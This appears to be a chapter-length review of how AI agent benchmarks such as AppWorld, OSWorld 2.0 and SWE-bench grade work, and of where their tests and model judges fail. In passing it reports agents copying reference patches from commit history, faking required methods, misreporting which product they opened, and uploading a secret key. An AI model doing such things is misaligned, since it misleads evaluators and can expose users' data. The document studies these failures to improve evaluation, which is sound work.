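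The frame condition is easier to test when all the relevant data is in a database. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated payment, music and other everyday apps, grades tasks by testing what changed in the apps' databases. In one task, the agent must request payment from the coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for this task. They check which tables changed and whether each new request is for the amount expected from its recipient. They also confirm that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing request, so an agent that cancelled an old request by mistake would fail.

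But Abrich found that an agent could bill the same coworker twice and still pass. The tests look up new payment requests by recipient, so two requests to one person merge into a single entry, and no test counts the requests. He repeated the last step of the correct solution in 48 AppWorld tasks, which came from 16 templates. The repetition changed nothing in 11 templates. In the other five it made an extra change, which the tests caught in three and missed in two. One of the misses was the double billing, and the other was a task in which the agent could add the same song to a queue twice. Adding one line of code per template to require the exact number of new entries rejected all six faulty attempts and still passed the correct ones.

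Abrich chose these edits after reading the graders' code, so the numbers don't show how often agents make the mistake. Of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 issued the same request twice. All 29 failed, nine of them on a test that required exactly one new request. None of these runs were on the two faulty kinds of task, so there is no evidence that the gap has inflated a published score.

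WorkArena's checker for forms tries to detect side effects with a script in the web page, which sets a flag if a field that the task doesn't mention is changed. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the checker only once, after submission, it passed all 36 attempts that had filled in a field the task didn't mention.

Running the checker after every field entry let it catch the extra field whenever the agent filled that field in first. If the agent filled it in last, the checker caught the change in a drop-down menu but missed it in a text box or in a field that links to another record. According to Abrich, a drop-down menu registers a change at once, while a text box registers it only when the user clicks elsewhere. If that next click submits the form, the page disappears before the checker reads the flag. Two agents could therefore leave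 identical records but get different verdicts because they filled in the fields in a different order. In a further test, a modified version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty attempts and accepted all 12 correct ones.

The simplest complete test would compare the entire final state with the expected one. Abrich suggests this as a replacement for separate tests in each template, but notes that some fields, such as timestamps, change legitimately and that some tasks have several valid end states. Legitimate changes are a severe problem on a full desktop, where ordinary use constantly alters logs, caches and lists of recent files.

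OSWorld 2.0, a 2026 successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks, instead looks for particular kinds of harm. On a subset of its tasks, eight checks test for problems such as the agent exposing a password, corrupting the user's documents, filling the disk or weakening the machine's security settings. In one attempt, the agent uploaded a software project with a secret access key in one of its files. In another, it downloaded 372 MB of audio to a machine with about 398 MB of free space, and the disk filled up.

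A rule that forbids every change the task doesn't require would also cover harms that nobody thought to list. This stricter rule is better for a task with a small database. Where comparing the complete state would produce many false alarms, a list of forbidden changes is more practical.

OSWorld 2.0 puts the results of its checks in a separate safety report, and they may not affect the task score. This keeps the score a simple measure of completed work, which is useful for comparing agents. But a high score doesn't mean the user would be happy with the result, and few people would call the upload a success once they knew about the key. A reader who sees only the task score can't tell whether an agent caused this sort of damage.

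### Tasks that take people over an hour

A single verdict gives useful information about a two-minute task, such as deleting cookies, but little about a failed attempt at a task that takes hours. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading a policy guide, collecting receipts from email, matching them with bank records and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim.

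A task's instruction requires more than it states, because many of the requirements are in the documents and messages that the agent is supposed to consult. Whoever writes the checker has to read the same sources and decide which one takes precedence when they conflict. Yuan and colleagues had two people complete each task independently, partly to make sure that the checker covered the intended result.

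Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, each of which contributes to the score. The grader checks them all against the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Ordinary code checks most of them. A model judge handles those that code can't, such as whether an email suits its context, by answering yes-or-no questions from a checklist. These judgements account for 11.53% of the total score, and at most half of the score for any one task.

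OSWorld 2.0 reports both binary and partial accuracy. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, binary accuracy counts a task as successful only if its final score is 1, while partial accuracy is the average score over all 108 tasks. The two can differ widely. In June 2026 the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but had an average score of 54.8%. They can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher average score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

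Binary accuracy is closer to what a user cares about, since an expense claim with one wrong field may be rejected. But it requires much more reliable tests for a long task than for a short one, because a single false rejection fails the whole attempt. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejected correct work a hypothetical 1% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless attempt would pass all of them with probability 0.99²⁷, or about 76%. The grader would therefore fail nearly a quarter of perfect attempts. The same errors would lower the average score of those attempts by only one percentage point if the checkpoints had equal weight.

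A weakness of the average score is that it depends on how the author divides the task. An agent that opens the right files and fills in the easy fields may score fairly well even if nobody could use its work. Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by reviewing whether each checkpoint represented meaningful progress and whether the weights were balanced. Both questions require judgement, so two careful authors could give the same unfinished claim quite different scores.

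### When the method is part of the instruction

A checker should accept any method only if the instruction doesn't specify one. Xie and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to use GIMP to cut a two-second clip out of a video. The agent instead used ffmpeg, a command-line video tool. A checker that examined only the resulting clip would pass this attempt, even though the agent ignored an explicit requirement.

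Sometimes the method leaves a trace in the file, so a closer look at the end state is enough. If the instruction for the expense workbook had asked for a formula, the checker could read the cell's contents as well as its value. In an OSWorld 2.0 presentation task, the agent was supposed to build an animated transition between slides, but GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered images that imitated one. In a video-editing task from the same benchmark, it aimed for a similar-looking video and neglected the editable timeline. A checker that compares only appearances could accept both results, while one that opens the project file can look for the transition and the timeline.

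If the method leaves no trace in the result, the checker needs the transcript or a log of the programs that ran. The task's author can also block an unwanted method beforehand, for example by not installing ffmpeg. This is more reliable than searching a log for every tool that could cut a video, but it makes the computer less realistic.

A harder case arises when a benchmark is meant to test a particular method but the instruction doesn't mention it. Yuan and colleagues describe operating graphical programs as the central thing that OSWorld 2.0 evaluates, yet the final-state score doesn't require it. They found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same grader but gave its agent a command line, which most of the official baselines lack, alongside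 the mouse and keyboard.

From the user's point of view, these agents deserve credit for whatever they finished without breaking a rule. But that credit is weak evidence that they can operate a graphical program, so the problem is task validity. Failing the attempts would be wrong, because it would punish agents for breaking a rule that nobody had given them. A benchmark can instead put the rule in the instruction, or record separately which route the agent took. Yuan and colleagues did the second in part of their analysis. They labelled attempts by three models according to whether the agent had handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it. An agent that took a shortcut around the difficulty counted as never having faced it.

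*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes the agent's route a larger part of the evaluation. Its tasks average 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order because each depends on the ones before it. The benchmark can therefore report where an agent fails and how efficiently it works. Claude Opus 5, for example, sometimes completed every subgoal but also spent more than 50 steps on unrelated actions. A checker that reads only the final state would not detect these extra steps. Someone paying for the agent's time would want to know about them, but they are no reason to fail a correct outcome unless the instruction limited the number of steps.

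## Using a software project's own tests as checkers

Writing a new checker for every task is slow, but programmers often write tests to go with their code, and these can serve as checkers. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turned 2,294 past fixes to 12 open-source Python projects into tasks for coding agents, and it grades each one with tests that the project's own developers wrote. AI companies came to treat SWE-bench and two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, as standard measures of coding ability. Because the scores had become so important, several teams have since checked the tests used for grading.

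### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. A developer later resolved it with a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) that contained both a fix and tests. SWE-bench rolls the project back to just before the fix. The agent gets the old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and returns a patch (a set of edits to the code). The grader applies the patch, adds the developer's tests and runs them.

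OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a patch succeeds only if it passes every test on two lists. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the developer's fix and pass after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent broke something that used to work. In the previous section's terms, FAIL_TO_PASS tests the postcondition and PASS_TO_PASS tests the frame condition.

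SWE-bench's lists of tests are per-task checkers, built to ensure that the developer's fix passes and the unchanged code fails. But an agent can write many other patches, and the developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular change. Nobody had a reason to check whether the tests would accept a different correct fix or reject a plausible wrong one.

### Filtering the original tasks

OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench was underestimating models. In one task, the issue reports that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores its `copy` option. To pass, a patch must make the function raise a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read.

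In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Each task received separate ratings from three developers, who scored it from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers had flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the 1,699 tasks and vague issues in 38.3%. OpenAI then built a set of 500 from the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the long ones as possible and drawing the rest at random. It named the set SWE-bench Verified.

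The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new benchmark's tasks were easier overall. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the filter had removed unfair tasks as well as hard ones.

The filter had two weaknesses. To notice that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to think of a different correct fix that the test would reject, and the reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the projects. They also had no rating scale for tests that were too weak and could mention that problem only in a free-text field.

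### The tasks that o3 kept failing

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

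In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict because they enforced implementation details that the issue left open. OpenAI's example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, to read type hints so that a diagram would show `a : String`. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If an agent's patch draws correct diagrams but gives its helper a different name, the import fails and the test file crashes before checking any diagrams.

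Another 18.8% had what OpenAI called wide tests, which check for features that the issue doesn't request. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue is about a solution that the function `nthroot_mod` misses. The function finds values of x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p, and it missed x = 0 when p divides a. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the issue they were given but fail the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

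The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the sample for its difficulty, and strict tests make tasks harder by rejecting correct solutions. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. That is a minimum, since the engineers didn't review the other 362, but it is already well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated.

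Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for strict tests in all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They gave two language models the issue and the tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks whose status was already fairly clear, this procedure caught 89% of those with strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. One flagged task is to stop a date-selection widget from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify a return value.

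Aggarwal and Hu tested whether the tests that model judges had flagged as too strict had actually hurt agents' results. They had a model loosen those tests, then reran 2,186 patches by leading agents that had failed only FAIL_TO_PASS tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these patches are surely wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the ones they inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The true gain is probably smaller, but it could still be many tasks.

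### SWE-Bench Pro and its repairs

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from 11 projects in several programming languages and usually involve changes to several files. People had added requirements and interface descriptions to each issue, partly to tell agents the names and values the tests depended on. These additions should have prevented failures like the pylint one.

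Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes how an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its code repository and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. OpenAI calls a task "broken" if it has any serious flaw, and many of these tasks can still be passed. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so any broken tasks among them would raise the total.

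Strict tests were again among the main faults, along with prompts that left out something the tests required. OpenAI had previously called the second fault "wide tests" but now names it as a problem with the prompt. Changing either the prompt or the tests can remove the mismatch. Other prompts were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in a task from the OpenLibrary project, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed its instructions failed.

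The audit also found low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested change that an incomplete fix can pass. The two reviews disagreed most on this fault, which the engineers judged to be the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, posted online just after OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, had already found that lenient tests were very common. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The same audit found a task whose tests were wrong. The developers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before they noticed, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

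In October 2026 the benchmark's makers at Scale AI worked with Reflection AI to release a corrected version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. The table lists each task under the fault that its main change addressed.

| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | Correct patch fails | 119 | 22 |
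| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct patch fails | 10 | 5 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Wrong patch passes | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | Correct patch fails | 228 | 19 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 changed or dropped tasks is much larger than OpenAI's count, but the two numbers measure different things. Most of the 228 repairs in the fifth row changed files that control grading, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection. Such a change prevents crashes and timeouts, and it doesn't imply that every agent had been graded incorrectly on the task.

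One of the repaired tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder's name when it couldn't read an application's name. Two agent setups did so and reported "Sample.app". The correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample", because the developer's fix removes the ".app" ending, a step the instruction didn't mention. Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the instruction and left the test alone. They did this throughout because, they argued, weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. If stating the hidden detail would have given the solution away, they dropped the task.

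The team also had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix, write a solution from the edited instruction alone. It added the edit to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution is strong evidence that the instruction is sufficient for at least one competent reader, but another engineer might still have made a different choice and failed.

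Every agent setup the team had tried on the old version failed the vuls task, but all five systems tested afterwards solved it. On the corrected benchmark, the best agent (Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code) solves 99.4% of the tasks. That score isn't directly comparable with scores on the old version, since the revision also removed 89 tasks and restricted agents' internet access. Still, the agent fails only four of 642 tasks, so many of the earlier failures almost certainly came from the benchmark.

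### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn, where resolving an issue requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. In the developer's test, both inputs have missing values at the same position. One agent's patch passes that test but crashes when only x has a missing value.

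To find more such cases, the team had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the developers' fixes. When a patch and a fix behaved differently, two researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original. They also found a fault in the program that reads test results from the log. If a test's name and result were on separate lines, for example, the program could record the wrong name and lose track of the test. Together, the new tests and the repaired program exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes. On the Verified leaderboard, the leading agent lost its 0.8-point advantage and tied with the runner-up for first place.

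SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so its PASS_TO_PASS tests check less of the rest of the program than the name suggests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full set of tests on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then built a tool called PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests meant to pass with the developer's fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify how the program should behave where the two patches differed. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate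 that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, and that this inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

The 51 undecided patches show why writing more tests cannot alone settle the error rate. A vague issue leaves the boundary of S, the set of acceptable outcomes, undefined, so readers will disagree about whether a new test in that region improves coverage or adds an unstated requirement.

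This problem affects *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the added-test studies. It used a language model to write tests for lines of code that no existing test exercised. The model also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches by the top 30 agents (19.8%), whereas *UTBoost*'s tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

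However, the researchers read their new tests and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details specific to the developer's fix. They corrected these before reporting the main results. Leaving those tasks out entirely reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one task, the issue is a request for Django, a framework for building websites, to pass a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, and the developer's fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches leave out the conversion, so they fail the new test, which supplies a password that isn't text. A careful programmer might well handle that case, but the issue doesn't clearly require it. The 19.8% figure is therefore best read as the share of patches that fail a demanding standard.

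### What the maintainers would accept

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

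Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 original human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. About half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

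Only some of these are clearly false accepts. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and those patches should not have passed the tests. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the issue hadn't asked the agent to follow. Those patches may have been correct fixes, but passing the tests didn't make them ready to use. METR also notes that a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise, which the agents did not.

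The study's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have merged. This does not necessarily contradict Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 61% of failed patches passed loosened tests, because Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks they already suspected, and a patch can pass a loosened test without being good enough to merge. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The maintainers' result is a reason to doubt the highest estimates of false rejects, but the sample is too small to support much more than that.

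### Memory as a way past strict tests

Suppose two agents write equally good fixes for the pylint issue. One learned pylint's later source code during training and names its helper function `get_annotation`, while the other names it `read_type_hint`. The first passes and the second fails because the hidden test also checks whether the agent knows the name the developer chose.

OpenAI found something similar in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, need a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a parameter with that name had appeared in Django "around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to add it.

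To see how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only one task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited much of the issue and the exact pattern that the fix had introduced for checking usernames. Such recitation proves that a model was trained on the material, but it doesn't show how many of the model's passes depended on that exposure. OpenAI also concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure, but it has less evidence for this than for the exposure itself.

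An agent can also pass a strict test honestly. It may infer the expected name from similar functions nearby, or happen to make the same choice as the developer. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks where the tests required an arbitrary detail and nearly every leading agent passed anyway. They suggest asking models to predict the hidden details from the issue, with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. If access to the code makes little difference and newer models do much better, memorization is the more likely explanation.

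Agents do pass such tests somehow on SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers judged 482 of the 731 tasks (66%) to be sound. Yet OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault was low test coverage, which makes a task easier to pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks where the usual fault was an unstated requirement, an overly strict test or a misleading prompt. Inference, luck and memory could each explain some of these passes.

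Copying could also inflate scores. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because, as The Decoder reports, some models had taken the solution from the project's commit history, the stored record of its past changes. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A copied patch contains every name and message that the hidden tests check for, so even strict tests will pass it.

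Blocking the network and removing the commit history stop an agent from looking up the answer, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since the public fixes are older than the models they tested. Their edits to the instructions reduce the advantage of having seen a fix in training. Once the vuls task says to remove the ".app" ending, an agent that has never seen the developer's code has the same information about what the test expects as one that remembers it.

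## Choosing between a shared rule, a tailored checker and a model judge

Software projects usually come with tests, but market reports and replies to angry customers don't, so benchmarks often use a model judge to grade them. A judge can also grade work that code could check, so a task's author often has three options: a rule shared by every task, a checker written for that task alone, or a judge.

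### What a model judge sees

A judge's verdict depends on which parts of the transcript it receives. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several judge designs for evaluating web agents. One gives the judge the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the final page. In another, a language model summarises how the page changed at each step, and the judge then rates the attempt from 1 to 5. The paper's own simpler judge receives the reasoning and actions plus either a final screenshot or the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page.

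Giving the judge more evidence did not reliably help. When GPT-4o mini was the judge and saw the final page only as a screenshot, 64.5% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. The share was 62.1% when it also had the page's accessibility tree, and 60.7% when it had neither. A judge that does almost as well without seeing the final page is probably relying on the agent's own account. In one attempt, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the attempt. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase.

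*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called the Universal Verifier, which gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. Long attempts can produce hundreds of screenshots, and a judge may overlook the important one among them, or never receive it if given only the last few. The Universal Verifier therefore rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion in a rubric, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion.

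### Rubrics for individual tasks

A rubric restricts what the judge can base its verdict on. In the Universal Verifier, a language model writes the rubric from the instruction alone. Rosset and colleagues found that when one model call both wrote and applied the rubric, the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. They attribute about half of the judge's improvement during development to better rubrics.

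Rubrics can have the same faults as code. A model that writes one often adds requirements that aren't in the task, as some SWE-bench tests do. Criteria can also depend on each other, so an agent that picks the wrong shirt loses marks for the shirt, its size and its price. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the instruction is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, the judge has to check what the shop had before choosing which criterion to apply. No rubric lists every possible harm, so the Universal Verifier checks separately for side effects such as an unrequested warranty.

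It also gives separate scores for process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall can get full marks for process but still fails on outcome, because the user has no product. A pass rate should use the outcome score.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) combines rubrics with tailored code. Its 130 tasks require long answers with citations from the live web, and each task has its own grading program. Because prices and stock change, the task's author can't store a correct answer, but knows what one must contain. If the task is to choose five pieces of furniture within a budget, the program uses a language model to extract each item, price and link from the answer. It then opens the linked pages and uses the model to check whether they support the claims.

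The program combines these results in a tree whose branches can be critical or non-critical. The score s(v) of a point v in the tree is

- 0, if any critical branch scores below 1;
- the average of the non-critical branches, if every critical branch scores 1;
- 1, if all its branches are critical and each scores 1.

If the budget is a critical branch and the five items are non-critical ones, an answer with four good items scores 0.8 if it is within budget and 0 if it is over. Simple averaging would give the over-budget answer most of the marks.

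To test the programs, a person marked 720 criteria by hand, covering 30 answers to 15 tasks, and disagreed with the programs on 35. After a second review, the team attributed 27 of the disagreements to mistakes by the person, seven to the programs and one to conflicting sources. By that count, the programs were right on 99% of criteria. The error rate per answer could be much higher, because the seven errors may have affected as many as seven of the 30 answers, and one error can decide whether an answer gets full marks. The reviewer was an experienced developer of these programs, which may have favored the programs in close cases. Even so, the 27 mistakes by a well-prepared person are a reason not to treat human marks as perfect.

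### Measuring a judge's agreement with people

Researchers usually test a judge on attempts that people have already marked as successes or failures. Precision is the share of attempts accepted by the judge that people also marked as successes, so false accepts lower it. Recall is the share of all successful attempts that the judge accepts, so false rejects lower it.

Plain agreement can mislead. If an agent fails 80% of its attempts, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

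κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "success". For the judge that rejects everything, both are 0.8 and kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

People disagree with each other too, so papers often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on code summaries and descriptions of code changes, warns that this comparison can make the judge look better than it is. Researchers typically compare the judge with a single label that combines several people's marks. Combining marks removes some individual mistakes and quirks, so the combined label is easier to agree with than any one person.

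Rosset and colleagues' main claim is that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, based on a kappa of 0.58 against majority labels and 0.53 to 0.57 between people. Kappa was only 0.39 between the verifier and people who hadn't yet seen its reasoning, and rose to 0.63 after those people saw it. About a sixth of their verdicts changed, nearly all from success to failure. The reasoning may have helped people notice real failures they had missed, but they may also have deferred to a confident explanation.

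### Rules and judges against expert labels

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks and had experts mark each one. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected many successful attempts. In one, the agent named the right national park in a full sentence, but the grader accepted only "Acadia National Park". The 12 model judges accepted many failed attempts, and none reached 70% precision. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1%.

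However, "rule-based" covers very different graders. The table lists each benchmark separately, using recall figures for the same data from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | GPT-4o judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 25.0% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| WebArena | Copies of everyday websites | 79.0% | 53.8% | 70.2% |
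| VisualWebArena | Similar sites, with images | 85.2% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| WorkArena | Short tasks on a business platform | 100.0% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| WorkArena++ | Longer tasks on that platform | 83.3% | 38.5% | 63.0% |

Answer comparison on AssistantBench did worst, and checks of database records on WorkArena did best. The AssistantBench percentages are very rough because they are consistent with only eight successes in total. Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast among recorded failures, with no wrong verdicts in 24 from WorkArena and five false rejections in 23 from WebArena. But they sampled these failures from Lù and colleagues' collection, so their result doesn't independently confirm the contrast. WorkArena++ also shows that good results on short tasks don't guarantee good results on longer ones.

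Neither kind of grader ranked the agents reliably. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a higher success rate than Qwen2.5-VL, 42.3% to 33.3%. The rules put Qwen ahead, 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the GPT-4o judge, 52.6% to 50.0%. Averaging the two graders' scores would still have put Qwen ahead.

Model judges can be strict. With o4-mini, WebJudge, the judge in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 47.8% on these attempts, close to the rules' results. The Universal Verifier is even stricter about false accepts. On two sets of web attempts, it passed only 1% and 8% of the failures, but it also rejected 32% and 31% of the successes.

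Even when a judge has a low rate of false accepts, many of the attempts it accepts can be failures if the agent fails often. In the set with the 8% rate, the published figures imply that the agent succeeded only about one time in six, and about a third of the attempts the judge accepted were failures.

Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful, and disputed eight. If that share held throughout, up to 27 of every 100 labelled successes would be failures. The rules accepted 56 of every 100 labelled successes and rejected 44. If all 27 failures were among those 44, the rules' true recall would be 56 out of 73, or about 77%. This is the most favourable case for the rules, and it extrapolates from a small sample marked under a different definition of success, but it makes the 55.9% recall figure look less secure.

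*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a better result. People marked attempts across 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores, and they confirmed 475 of 480 acceptances and overturned 25 of 480 rejections. That 5.2% error rate is a share of rejections, while the Universal Verifier's 31% is a share of real successes, so the two aren't comparable. At the 5.2% rate, a judge that accepts half of all attempts misses about 5% of successes, and one that accepts a tenth misses about 32%. The study's overall agreement of 97% suggests that its judge accepted roughly half.

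Agreement between model judges and people varies widely in other recent results. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge with notes on what each task required reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater, though the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), two people's scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of 48 samples, while the judge was that close to their average on only 68.8%. High agreement on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that the judge used on another benchmark works.

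### Giving the judge only part of the work

Code and a model judge can also grade a task together. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated phone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. For each task, an annotator writes down the smallest set of actions that would make the required changes. The agent may read and search freely, but each of its changes has to match one of the annotator's. The number of changes must match too, so an extra email fails the attempt. Code compares exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and the judge decides whether the text of a message is equivalent to the annotator's. Code also checks that actions come after the ones they depend on and, where the task sets a time, that they fall within the allowed window.

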